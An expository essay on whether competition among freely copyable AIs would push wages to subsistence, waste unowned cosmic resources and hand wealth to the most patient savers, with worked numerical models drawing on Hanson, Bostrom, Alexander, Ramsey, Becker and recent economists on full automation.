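# Malthusian competition and the burning of the cosmic commons as arguments against a market order among AIs

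## Three charges against a market order of AIs

In a market order, many independent owners deal with each other through property, prices and contracts, and no one is in overall control. World trade is a rough example. Shipping lines, farms and banks buy from one another across nearly two hundred countries, and no single government rules them all. Writers on the long-run future disagree about how such an order would turn out if AI systems did most of the work, owned or managed much of the property, and could copy themselves as easily as people now copy a file. Some expect property and contract to keep working, perhaps with a few added treaties. Others think competition among such AIs would push pay as low as it can go, eliminate much of what people care about and waste much of the reachable universe. They conclude that a single authority has to set limits for everyone.

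The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gave that authority its usual name, a singleton. It is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own existence and to control major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A national government is a small-scale model of one. It can forbid every factory on a river to dump waste, and no factory gains by ignoring the rule if the police are competent. But it has foreign rivals, so it is not a singleton, and even a government of the whole Earth would not be one if independent space colonies lay within reach. The category is otherwise very wide, and Bostrom includes a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful machine, and even a moral code whose followers enforce it on each other. Shops and prices could survive inside any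 of these, but a market order has no one at the top who can tell all the owners to stop.

The charge about wages is that copying would push pay down towards subsistence, the level that just covers a worker's upkeep, which for an AI means hardware, energy and maintenance. *If Uploads Come First*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1994), considers "uploads", software models of individual human brains. Hanson reasoned that even a few uploads willing to copy themselves would keep adding workers to a trade until its pay fell close to the least any of them would accept. Human workers in the same trade would face the same pay. Hanson did not offer this as a case against markets. He expected total wealth to rise, so that people who held shares and land as well as skills could end up richer, and he preferred a tax on copies to a ban.

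Another worry is that many rounds of competition could change what the workers are like. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes minds that outsource more and more of their thinking to specialised modules because doing so is efficient, until nothing conscious remains. The result would be a rich and technologically advanced society with nobody to enjoy the wealth. In a milder version, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except drudgery. The losers in this competition would be what Bostrom calls eudaemonic agents, which stay conscious and pursue activities worthwhile in themselves, even when this makes them less efficient.

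The remaining charge concerns the cosmic commons, the matter and energy beyond Earth that nobody yet owns. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled an expanding wave of settlement without enforceable property rights in the systems ahead of it. He found that only the colonists whose strategies gave the highest sustainable speed would stay near the leading edge. If speed takes a lot of resources, the settlers burn much of the matter and energy they came for.

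### Selection, and why copying matters to it

All three arguments depend on selection, the process by which types that multiply or gain resources faster become a larger share of the population. This can happen without anyone intending it or fighting. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander 2014) gives the human example of Quiverfull, a Christian movement whose members aim to have as many children as possible. Its supporters calculate that if they start as 2% of the population and have eight children per family while everyone else has two, they will make up half the population within three generations. The arithmetic is right, because their numbers quadruple each generation, from 2 to 8 to 32 to 128, while everyone else's stay at 98.

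But the plan depends on the children sharing their parents' outlook, and according to the movement's own article, about 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. If only a fifth of Quiverfull children stay, eight births yield 1.6 adherents to replace two parents, and the movement shrinks. Selection needs inheritance as well as fast reproduction, and human families pass on values slowly and unreliably. An upload's copy starts with exactly the original's values and is ready to work at once, which is why Hanson expected evolution to become a powerful force on values again once copying began.

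### Where the arguments came from

The oldest source of these arguments is Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834), who argued that higher pay leads working families to raise more surviving children, who then compete for work and drive pay back down. Two centuries of rising incomes seemed to refute him. Bostrom replies that incomes rose because human reproduction is slow and many people want few children, and that neither has to be true of software. Hanson revived the wage argument in 1994 and added the settlement race in 1998. Bostrom, who was circulating a draft by May 2001, combined both with the worry about lost values in 2004 and concluded that only a singleton could control the process. Scott Alexander published his essay on the blog Slate Star Codex in July 2014. In July 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith returned to the question in a talk in San Francisco, asking whether good values can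 compete at all.

A good deal of later discussion borrows its vocabulary from *Meditations on Moloch*. Alexander takes Moloch, a god of child sacrifice, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses him to represent any system that its own members dislike and cannot leave. He calls the mechanism a multipolar trap. Competitors can gain an advantage by giving up something they value, and those who do so displace those who refuse. Once every survivor has made the trade, nobody is ahead any more and the thing they gave up is gone. His fourteen examples range from arms races to cancer.

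Alexander asks why life is not already much worse, and finds four restraints: spare resources, physical limits on how hard anyone can push a body or a worker, the need for firms to please customers and politicians to please voters, and coordination. He thinks technology weakens the first three. For instance, a coffee plantation has to offer conditions good enough to attract pickers, but only until a robot can pick coffee more cheaply. A community that isolates itself will still face outside armies and products. He hopes for a "Gardener", a superintelligent machine with human values that keeps every competitor in check, which amounts to a singleton. The reply *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that he seems to assume wholly selfish behaviour, and that the outlook improves considerably if behaviour is only 95% selfish.

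### How a commons loses its value

A commons is a resource that anyone may use, such as free kerbside parking or fish in the open sea. In economics, rent is income from owning something scarce that cannot be copied, such as what the owner of the only car park beside a stadium earns on match days. A commons could yield rent too, but under open access, competition among users eliminates it.

Suppose each boat on a lake costs $20 a day to run, including the wage its crew could earn elsewhere. A lone boat would land fish worth $110 a day, and each additional boat lowers the value of every boat's daily catch by $10.

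| Boats | Catch per boat | Total catch | Total cost | Rent from the lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $90 | $270 | $60 | $210 |
| 5 | $70 | $350 | $100 | $250 |
| 6 | $60 | $360 | $120 | $240 |
| 8 | $40 | $320 | $160 | $160 |
| 10 | $20 | $200 | $200 | $0 |

The lake yields the most profit with five boats. The owner of a sixth would still launch it, since it lands $60 of fish for $20. The other five lose $10 each, so the newcomer's $40 gain costs the rest $50. Owners keep adding boats for the same reason until there are ten, when each boat just covers its costs. Twice as many boats then land a smaller total catch than five did, and the lake yields nothing beyond the crews' ordinary wages. Economists call this loss rent dissipation. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced the troubles of real fisheries to it. The biologist Garrett Hardin (1968), in *The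 Tragedy of the Commons*, made the same point with cattle on a shared pasture, where a herdsman who adds an animal keeps nearly the whole gain and bears only a fraction of the damage.

The standard economic remedy is ownership. A single owner of the lake, even one who doesn't fish, would stop at five boats because the owner would bear the loss caused by a sixth. Issuing five transferable permits would also limit the number of boats to five. A fisher would pay up to $50 a day for a permit, so its price would capture the rent that was lost. Hardin accepted private property as a remedy where fences are possible. For air and flowing water, which can't be fenced, he wanted laws and taxes, or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

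The economist Jonathan Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, thinks Hardin was wrong to blame free choice and growing numbers in a finite world. He blames the lack of an exclusive right, and points out that two fishers are enough to start wasteful competition. If Karpoff is right, the market order has not yet reached an unowned frontier in space, and the obvious response to a settlement race is to extend property rights there. But he also reports the economist Harold Demsetz's finding that private rights develop when the losses from open access exceed the cost of defining and enforcing them, and nobody knows what it costs to enforce a claim on another star. There are also options besides private ownership and government control. The encyclopedia entry *Tragedy of the commons* recounts how Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel Prize in 2009 for showing that communities can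 manage a shared resource through their own rules, without direction from above.

### Shared waste and lost ground

Carlsmith's talk distinguished between contests that leave everyone worse off than under an agreement they could have made and contests in which nothing is wasted but one set of values loses ground to another. Much of the earlier writing blurs this distinction, and the case for central control depends heavily on it.

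Alexander's example of shared waste is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, they all earn nothing. If every farm runs a filter, which costs $300 a month, each earns $700, but a farm that switches its filter off earns $999 and leaves the others with $699. A filter saves its owner only $1, so no farm acting alone has reason to run one. Yet every owner would sign a binding contract to filter, because they all prefer $700 to nothing. Without the contract, mild goodwill might not be enough. If being 95% selfish means counting a neighbour's dollar as five cents, a $300 filter is worth only about $51 to its owner.

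Suppose two groups of owners have perfectly safe property. One holds 90% of all wealth, spends freely on music, leisure and friendship, and grows 5% richer each year. The other holds 10%, reinvests nearly everything and grows 10% richer each year. After about 47 years they are equally rich, and then the second group pulls ahead. Nobody has stolen or burned anything, and by then the first group is almost ten times as rich as when it started. Whether this counts as a loss depends on what one thinks the rest of the world's resources are for. Bostrom thinks it does. He distinguishes being driven to extinction from becoming a shrinking fraction of the whole, and regards even the second as a disaster, because the growing group takes up resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives.

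There is no contract here that both groups would plainly want, because the thrifty owners lose nothing from the contest. The others would have to pay them to hold back or force them to. Sometimes the thrifty owners would accept a price, so agreement can solve this problem but might not. An agent that wants expansion for its own sake may not accept any price, since a treaty to expand less takes away the only thing it cares about.

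Several familiar examples mix the two. Alexander imagines an island of rats that make art until the island becomes overcrowded. A sect that gives up art for scavenging then slowly replaces the rest. If the scavengers miss their art, all the rats would gain from a pact to limit the population. But if the scavengers never cared for art, the artists have simply lost, and a pact would have to be forced on the scavengers.

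The charges against a market order divide in a similar way. A settlement race looks like the fish farms as long as the racers want the resources for something other than racing. The loss of eudaemonic values looks more like the two groups of owners, although Bostrom notes that it involves some shared waste, because a million people may each want such values to survive and each leave it to the others to preserve them. Falling wages fit neither pattern neatly. A pact to limit copying would raise the pay of existing workers, but their employers would bear the cost, and some copies who would have been glad to live on low pay would never exist.

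There are also options besides a market order and a singleton. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* lists three conditions that could each keep competition from determining the future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a defensive advantage large enough that a community can ignore its rivals. Early foragers had none of these. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Within some thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they displaced.

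## Why free copying drives wages to subsistence

Malthus described a trap in which higher pay leads to population growth, which pushes pay back down. Europe was escaping this trap at about the time he described it. Average income rises only while output grows faster than population, as output has for about two hundred years.

Slow human reproduction helped by capping population growth. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes around fifteen years to mature. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a North American religious group who averaged nine children per family for a century. Even at that rate, a population grows only 4.5-fold in a generation, or about 6% a year if generations are 25 years apart and every child survives to have a family. World output grows only about 4% a year, so a planet of Hutterites might well have stayed poor. The escape also required most people to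 want far fewer children. Slow reproduction helped preserve that preference, because a few centuries is only about a dozen generations, too few for the minorities who want large families to become the majority. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium and thinks it would probably end, given enough time, even if technology stopped advancing.

Copying removes both protections. Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double in days. At one doubling a week, a single worker would have about 4.5 quadrillion copies after a year, but the actual rate would depend on the supply of hardware and money.

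### How the gap closes

Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Suppose she earns $100 a day and a copy of her costs $20 a day to run, hardware included. An investor offers to lend the money for the copy's brain and body. The copy already knows contract law, so it starts work immediately and repays the loan from the $80 left over. To agree, the original only has to believe that the copy would find its life worth living, even in debt.

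Each new copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers the wage a little. At $60 a day, another copy still brings in a profit of $40, and at $30 it still brings in $10. Lending stops when the wage just covers upkeep and the cost of the loan. Lawyers gain nothing by refusing to copy themselves, because they face the same wage. Copies of one willing lawyer can fill the whole trade, and Hanson expects a large fraction of all contract lawyers to be copies of one person. If no upload knows a trade yet, the lender adds the cost of training to the loan, and the process takes longer.

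Copying could stop early if no capable upload thought another copy worth making at the going wage. Hanson doubts that this would last, because the few who accept the lowest pay would multiply fastest, and investors would look for them as the most likely to repay. The firmer limit is subsistence, where any further cut in living standards would reduce a copy's output so much that it could no longer cover its costs. Subsistence still includes any rest or comfort that improves a copy's work enough to cover the expense.

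### The model with numbers

Let output be

Y = A · T^0.4 · L^0.6

Here T is a resource that nobody can make more of, such as land with sunlight falling on it. L is the number of copies at work, and A is the level of technology. Each copy costs c a day to run. In a competitive market a worker earns what one more worker adds to output, which here is 0.6 · A · (T/L)^0.4. The wage falls as copies crowd onto the same land. Copying stops when the wage equals c, which happens when

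L = T · (0.6 · A / c)^2.5

If A doubles, the number of copies rises by a factor of 2^2.5, or about 5.7, and the wage returns to c. Wages are always 60% of output in this model and rent is the other 40%, so output and rent also rise 5.7-fold.

Suppose there are 1,000 plots of land, A starts at 10, and a copy costs $6 a day to run.

| Stage | Copies | Daily wage | Daily output | Daily rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
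| Old technology | 1,000 | $6.00 | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| A doubles, no new copies yet | 1,000 | $12.00 | $20,000 | $8,000 |
| Copying under way | 2,000 | $9.09 | $30,310 | $12,130 |
| Copying complete | 5,657 | $6.00 | $56,570 | $22,630 |

The better technology doubles the workers' pay, but only until new copies arrive. The rent on a plot rises from $4 to $22.63 a day and stays there. An economy can therefore grow rich very fast while every worker earns only enough to cover upkeep.

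Technology might instead make copies cheaper to run. If c halves to $3, the number of copies again rises 5.7-fold, but the wage falls to $3 and rent rises only 2.8-fold. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) also examines falling machine costs, using a standard growth model. While computers are expensive, they do only a few jobs and raise human wages by making the remaining jobs more valuable. Once they are cheap enough to replace people, wages fall with the price of computers. If computer prices halve every two years, as Hanson assumed, world growth jumps from 4.3% to 45% a year, so output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Human incomes can still rise quickly if humans keep a constant fraction of all capital.

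Prices have recently fallen much faster than Hanson assumed. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or roughly thirteenfold a year. It also estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. An agent that matches a 2023 benchmark score is not a whole worker, so these figures are only a rough guide to future values of c.

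### Transfer or failure

Copying dissipates rent only where the scarce resource has no owner. Rent is the output left after paying to run the copies. In the table, every copy works on land that somebody owns, so copying stops where rent is largest and no output goes to waste. The fishing boats kept coming to the open lake because nobody charged them for the fish. If the plots were also free to use, copies would keep arriving until there were about 20,300 of them and the rent was zero.

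Where the land has an owner, the fall in wages is a transfer from workers to the owner. If copying continues until wages reach subsistence, rather than being frozen at 1,000 copies after the technology improves, the existing workers lose $6 a day each, or $6,000 in all, and the landowners gain $14,630. The landowners could repay the workers in full and keep more than half of the gain, but the market does not require them to.

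Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, think this transfer also reflects a market failure, because people cannot insure themselves against being replaced by machines. If people could buy such insurance before knowing whether they would be workers or innovators, they would, and the winners would then pay the losers under contract. The insurance doesn't exist, partly because nobody can write a policy against an invention that nobody has yet thought of. In their view, redistribution therefore moves the economy closer to what a perfect market would have done. They add that once machines make labour reproducible, the gains flow to whatever remains irreproducible. A government can tax that income without discouraging anything, since a tax on land does not reduce the amount of land. In the example, a 27% tax on rent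 would restore the original workers' lost pay.

The payments would have to go to a fixed list of people. Suppose the government instead guaranteed $12 a day to every copy, old or new. Raising 5,657 wages from $6 to $12 would cost $33,940 a day, already more than the entire rent. Anyone could then spend $6 on running another copy and collect $12, so the number of claims would keep growing. Bostrom concludes that a guaranteed income combined with unlimited copying would go bankrupt very quickly, even with spectacular economic growth. Settling space would not prevent this, because settlers moving outward at the speed of light in every direction gain resources in proportion to a power of the time elapsed, whereas copies multiply exponentially and would eventually outgrow those resources. A welfare state for AIs would need either a rule about who qualifies or a limit on copying.

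### Who owns the copies, and who owns the land

If firms own the copies and pay them nothing, the $6 a day goes directly to the firms' suppliers of power and hardware, and the number of copies, the output and the rent stay the same. Hanson's growth model gives the same result whether investors own the machines or the machines own themselves and repay their debts, since in both cases whoever paid for the machine has to recover the money from its work.

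Ownership does affect who profits during copying and whether anyone asks for the copy's consent. An AI that owns itself, unlike an owned one, can refuse to copy itself for low pay or save some early earnings to buy a plot of land. Hanson thought it especially unwise to treat uploads as property. Many groups in a society could seize power if they banded together, but he expected revolt mainly from groups sharply separated from everyone else.

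For humans, owning land matters more. Suppose the original 1,000 workers are people who each own one plot. After the technology improves but before copying starts, each receives $12 in wages and $8 in rent. When copying is complete, each receives $6 in wages and $22.63 in rent, and could stop working and still have more than before. A person without a plot drops from $12 to $6. If food and shelter cost $9 a day, that person cannot live on wages, because wages have fallen to the cost of an AI's upkeep.

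Most people today own little besides their ability to work. Hanson advised them to diversify early, even by selling shares of their future wages, but he suspected that many would not and would later demand that politicians fix the mistake. Bostrom is gloomier, even about people who own assets. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 18* quotes him describing a future in which most humans are very poor, idle rentiers living off their savings. This could happen even while total rent soars. If the 1,000 landowners had 5,657 heirs, for example, each heir would be back to $4 a day. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, models humans and machines as two populations that grow according to what they consume and compete for the same fixed land and energy. Inheritance and saving would determine who ends up owning the plots.

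### Whether a subsistence life is a bad one

Hanson does not think falling pay per copy is bad from the copies' point of view. An upload who makes copies has shown that she prefers many poorer copies to one richer self, much as parents accept the expense of children. Because a copy begins with exactly her memories and values, she knows fairly well what it will think of the arrangement. Her consent is therefore arguably better evidence of the copy's view than a parent's consent is of a child's.

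But we can infer little from her choice about how most people would fare. Selection fills the population with those who will accept the worst terms, and Hanson himself expects lenders to seek out candidates with "the most extreme and pliable values". The argument also does not apply to copies whose owners never asked them. And those who agreed to a loan may no longer consent if wages fall so low that they cannot repay it.

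A wage that just covers an AI's upkeep does not necessarily give it a life that is just barely worth living. A cheerful AI that needs little might do very well on $6 a day, while another might be miserable on $60. In the example, copying lowers the pay of each of 1,000 workers by $6 a day and creates 4,657 new lives. Someone who thinks those lives are good and counts creating good lives as a benefit could welcome the result, but someone who thinks they are bad, or who cares only about workers who already exist, would not. If the copies feel nothing, only the effect on humans is left to consider.

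### Wages after full automation

Economists who have recently studied full automation mostly agree that human labour's share of income would shrink towards zero, but they disagree about whether wages must fall.

*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett 2025) uses nearly the same model as above but adds ordinary capital such as factories. AGI here means a technology that can replace human workers in every task. Better technology can keep wages up for a long time, and Barnett thinks it may well do so in the near term, but it cannot do so forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, scarce land and energy push wages down to the cost of running an AI, which could be less than a human needs to buy food. Barnett guesses there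 is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below human subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

A common reply appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Barnett accepts the principle but denies that it protects wages. It implies that humans will have something to sell, but they could earn only $2 a day from it.

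Philip Trammell, in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, argues that such predictions depend mostly on the fixed resource. Wages reliably fall when machines are close to perfect substitutes for people and doubling all the workers and machines less than doubles output. How far they fall depends on how much the fixed resource matters. With the exponent of 0.4 used above, it takes 5.7 times as many workers to halve the wage. With an exponent of 0.05, it would take about a million times as many. Trammell points out that natural resources receive a fairly small share of income today, so the downward pull on wages looks weak near current conditions. It could strengthen a great deal as AIs fill up the available land. Barnett, replying to the essay, found the two analyses compatible and thought the conditions for falling wages fairly plausible.

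Trammell also questions the assumption that c, the cost of a copy, stays low. If a kilowatt-hour of electricity can do a day's skilled work, buyers will bid up its price, and the owner of the power plant will be paid well for it. The gap between the wage and c can close because the wage falls or because c rises. The worked example holds c fixed, so only the wage can change.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which machines can do everything and a worker earns the value of the computing power needed to replace her. If copying an accountant's daily work would use compute that could otherwise produce $300 of output, the accountant earns $300 a day. Her wage stops keeping pace with the economy, but total wages end up no lower than before AGI. Restrepo argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce, so the wider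 economy must pay them at least that much to keep them.

The argument works only if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. A zone without AGI also needs land and energy, and would have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo acknowledges this, but replies that people's combined income from wages and land rents would still rise. That does not help a worker who owns no land. Trammell identifies another way wages could fall, even when land is plentiful. As machines that work without people become more profitable, investors may stop buying the tools that make human workers productive. Restrepo's comparison avoids this problem because it assumes that production before AGI uses only human labour, so there is no investment in tools to lose.

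Hanson and Restrepo also differ over work that customers want a human to do. In Hanson's model, if such work keeps a constant 5% weight in production, human wages rise with the world economy. Restrepo concludes that wages have a ceiling, assuming that enough computing power can make up for any missing human touch. In his example, a parent with a sick child would choose a machine's diagnosis over a human doctor's if the machine's were far better.

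Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect wages to collapse but living standards to rise sharply, because people also receive income from investments and other sources. They have an interest in this conclusion, since their company, Mechanize, is in the business of automating work. But the arithmetic is sound for anyone who owns enough assets or has a secure claim on those who do.

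For everyone else, much depends on taxes, and most governments today rely heavily on taxing wages. In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend shifting towards taxes on consumption as labour income shrinks, and taxing rents heavily throughout. If AGI systems controlled large resources and used them for purposes that involve no human consumption, these taxes would no longer be enough, and the government would have to tax the systems' capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing stock, where taking more now leaves less to grow for later. In their simplest version, the best annual tax rate equals the human discount rate, which is how much less people value consumption for each year it is delayed. Economists often put this rate at about 4%. Unlike land, new data centres could be built abroad to avoid the tax, so governments that want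 to tax AGI capital would have some reason to agree on a common rate.

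## Patient savers and the lowest discount rate

If wages fall to the cost of upkeep, whoever owns the land and machines receives the rest of what the economy produces. An old result in economics suggests that in a market that lasts long enough, nearly everything ends up belonging to the agents with the lowest discount rate, meaning those who least mind waiting to consume.

The idea goes back to *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), by the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey. He mainly wanted to know how much of its income a nation should save, but at the end of the paper he imagined families that live for ever, each with its own constant discount rate. If the interest rate is 3%, a family with a discount rate of 1% gains by waiting, so it saves and grows richer. A family with a discount rate of 5% would rather spend now, so it runs down its savings and then borrows. This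 continues until the savers reach what Ramsey called bliss, where more income would add nothing to their enjoyment, and the borrowers can barely stay alive after paying interest.

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, reached a similar result without assuming bliss or letting households borrow against future wages. With a fixed number of workers, each extra machine adds less to output than the last, so saving lowers the return on capital. The most patient household keeps saving until the return has fallen to its own discount rate, say 1%. At that return, a household with a discount rate of 2% has no reason to hold capital, so it spends what it has and then lives on wages. In the long run, the interest rate settles at the lowest discount rate in the population, and the most patient household owns all the capital. Mitra and Sorger, in *On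 Ramsey's conjecture*, later proved that this happens after some finite time.

Impatient households end up better off in Becker's model than in Ramsey's because they can't borrow against their future wages. That limit does little to protect humans if competition from AI copies has already pushed wages below the price of food.

### How a small difference compounds

The speed of the process is easy to work out for owners with logarithmic utility, who value a 1% rise in consumption equally whether they are rich or poor. Call the yearly return on wealth r and the discount rate d. A dollar saved for a year grows by r, but the owner values the later consumption less by d. Under logarithmic utility the best plan is therefore to let consumption grow at r − d a year. Paying for a stream of consumption that starts at c and grows at that rate takes

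c / (r − (r − d)) = c / d

in wealth today. An owner who plans to use all of a fortune W therefore sets c / d equal to W, which means spending d · W each year. The fortune earns r · W, so it grows at r − d.

Suppose a patient owner with a discount rate of 1% starts with $1 million, and an impatient one with a rate of 2% starts with $99 million. If the return is 5%, their fortunes grow at 4% and 3% a year. The ratio of the patient owner's fortune to the other's grows at 1% a year whatever the return is, because both earn the same return. The patient owner catches up after ln(99) / 0.01, or about 460 years, and has 99% of the wealth after another 460.

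| Gap in discount rates | Years to parity, starting with 1% of wealth | Years to parity, starting with a millionth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 4,595 | 13,816 |
| 0.5 points | 919 | 2,763 |
| 1 point | 460 | 1,382 |
| 2 points | 230 | 691 |
| 5 points | 92 | 276 |

The gap in discount rates affects the wait far more than starting wealth does. Starting with a ten-thousandth as much wealth only triples the wait, while a gap a tenth as wide makes it ten times as long. The wait also depends on the utility function. By the general formula in *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate*, if extra consumption loses its value twice as fast as under logarithmic utility, the two owners above spend 3% and 3.5% of their wealth instead of 1% and 2%. That halves the difference in growth and delays parity to about 919 years.

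### Whether the impatient become poor

If the return stayed at 5%, the impatient owner would be almost a million times richer by the date of parity. In Becker's economy the return falls to 1%, which is less than that owner spends, so the fortune shrinks. The same difference in patience can therefore leave the impatient owner with a smaller share of a vast economy or with nothing, depending on whether the return falls.

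Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect returns to capital to stay high for a long time once machines can do all the work. In the past, extra hammers were of little use without workers to use them, so when the rich saved more, they lowered their own returns and raised wages, which limited inequality. Because robots could replace those workers, Trammell and Patel think the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate indefinitely is probably right about an automated future, though it was wrong about the past. Scarce natural resources would eventually lower returns, but Trammell and Patel estimate that these resources earn about 5% of world income and see few signs of that share rising soon.

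One prediction is that the world will pass to those who start out richest, save most, take the right amount of risk and can commit their heirs to do the same. Until now, a family that squandered its fortune could send its children out to work, but after full automation neither the spender nor the heirs could earn the money back.

Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that labour would earn nothing only under very specific conditions. As long as some tasks still require people, he argues, the old correction still operates, and a tax on capital would hurt workers by leaving them with less equipment. This is a good objection to taxing capital heavily now, but it leaves open what happens if the economy reaches full automation.

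Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated assumptions that may be false. One is that humans will keep owning the capital. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay disputes this, predicting that AIs will understand new kinds of capital better than human investors do and that the human share will fall to roughly zero. If AIs can own property, Becker's result gives another reason to expect the human share to fall. If humans own 99% of everything and AIs with discount rates two percentage points lower own the rest, the AIs would catch up in 230 years, even with no advantage in skill.

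### Why patient investors do not own the world already

No patient dynasty seems to have taken over, even though people have collected interest for thousands of years. In *Ancestor Worship is Efficient*, Hanson reports that land rents imply returns above 9% a year from 3000 BC to 1350 AD. *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* quotes him as saying that even at 2% a year, an investment would grow by a factor of 10^100 in 12,000 years. Hanson (2018) points out in *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* that returns have long stayed well above growth rates. If long-term investors had already won, their saving would have pushed returns down.

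One explanation Hanson considers for human impatience is genetic. A child carries half of a parent's genes, so natural selection favours valuing resources for the next generation at about half their present worth. In 1994 Alan Rogers calculated that this implies a long-run interest rate of about 2% a year. An exact copy of an AI would share everything with the original, so the factor of a half would disappear. A commenter on Hanson's post attributes most human impatience to ageing instead, and software need not age. On both accounts, AIs could be much more patient than people.

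Running faster, however, can raise a copy's discount rate. A copy that thinks 100 times as fast as a human experiences a century every calendar year. If it discounts by 1% for each year it experiences, its discount rate per calendar year is about 100%, and it would quickly lose its wealth to slower copies. Hanson suggests in *Long Views Are Coming* that slow-running copies should make the long-term decisions.

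He is more inclined to think the dynasties are missing because cultures have not yet learned how to make long-term plans or whom to trust with the money. The record of long-lived funds supports this view. In the comments on *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach*, the essayist Gwern cites an estimate that 99% of organisations die within a century. At that rate, a fund's chance of lasting 460 years is less than one in a billion. Very few of the Islamic world's many thousands of perpetual charities survive, and none of the endowed temples and hospitals of Greece and Rome do. The trustees of the American Wellington Burt's fortune lost about 75% of its real value in almost a century, even though none of it was expropriated.

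Trammell replies that many such failures had a common cause. If a region has a 0.5% chance each year of a conquest that destroys every charity in it, a billion charities there could all vanish even though each had a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. At that rate, the chance of reaching parity after 460 years would be about 10%. Those odds are poor, but they may be good enough for a donor who cares about very large sums.

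Benjamin Franklin's gifts show that a fund can survive and still grow more slowly than the economy. He left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, and after 200 years the two funds held about $5 million and $2.3 million. One commenter calculates that a sum that grew as fast as the American economy would have reached about $380 million. Part of the shortfall arose because Franklin's will let the cities spend much of the money after the first century.

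### What has to hold for centuries

Losses that strike every owner equally do not change the date of parity. The patient owner's advantage shrinks only if large, slow-spending funds face a higher risk. In the example, an extra 1% yearly chance of confiscation would cancel the whole advantage on average. Gwern thinks the risk grows with size, and mentions that the Catholic Church owned about a quarter of England before the Crown seized its property. Another commenter answers that a stable world government or an automated legal system could make confiscation very rare. A patient saver might therefore be safest under a singleton, if it chose to respect property.

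The owner's values also have to last. Ramsey assumed that later generations would not selfishly consume their inheritance. If one heir in ten is a spendthrift and a generation lasts 30 years, a fortune has about a 20% chance of surviving 460 years. Copies of an AI begin with the original's values, which removes the main source of this risk, although retraining or a software fault could still change those values. Human founders have used trusts to bind their heirs. English common law restricted this by requiring a gift to take effect within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the founder made it. Hanson calls such restrictions a refusal to enforce mutually beneficial deals. A growing number of American states have abandoned the rule.

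A flat wealth tax slows both owners equally, so it doesn't change who wins. A progressive tax can stop the process, because the patient owner loses the advantage by paying one percentage point more. Trammell and Patel favour a progressive tax, but think it would need international agreement because owners can invest elsewhere. At an interest rate of 100%, an investor who starts with equal amounts in two countries and puts all new money into the low-tax one has twice as much there within a year. They also consider requiring everyone to spend a minimum share of their wealth. American law already requires foundations to spend 5% of their assets a year, but that would hardly restrain a fund earning many times that rate.

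New arrivals can also keep ownership spread out. In Bouché and Pakhnin's *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, new households keep entering the economy without any wealth, and in some cases the less patient households permanently keep part of the capital. An economy that continually creates new AIs, each with its own account and no inheritance, would resemble this model more than Becker's.

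### Patience is not enough

An owner also has to invest well. In 1992, Lawrence Blume and David Easley compared investors who all save the same fraction of their wealth. The winner among them follows the Kelly rule, which maximises the average growth rate of wealth. In a long series of even-money bets, each with a 60% chance of winning, an investor following this rule stakes a fifth of their wealth each time. An investor who stakes everything each time will almost certainly go broke.

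In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) then let saving vary as well. In complete markets, where people can insure or bet on every possible event, only discount rates and the accuracy of beliefs determine who survives. Suppose a coin is fair, but the patient owner thinks it lands heads 60% of the time. The owner stakes a fifth of their fortune on heads, so one win and one loss turn $100 into $96. Made once a year, this bet costs the owner about 2% of their wealth annually. With a discount rate of 1%, the mistaken owner then does no better than a well-informed owner with a rate of 3%, and loses to one with a rate of 2%.

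The result does not hold in incomplete markets. For example, an owner who cannot buy insurance may save heavily out of fear and outlast someone more patient but less anxious. Since nobody can yet buy insurance against most of what AI might bring, patience is probably a strong advantage but not a decisive one. Blume and Easley later added that even in complete markets, meeting their conditions does not guarantee survival.

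### What the winner gets

The patient owner in the example spends 1% of a growing fortune every year. The owner's consumption overtakes the rival's after about 529 years, some 70 years after the owner's wealth does. In Becker's economy, once the return has fallen to the winning household's discount rate, saving more is no longer worthwhile, and the household consumes all its income from then on.

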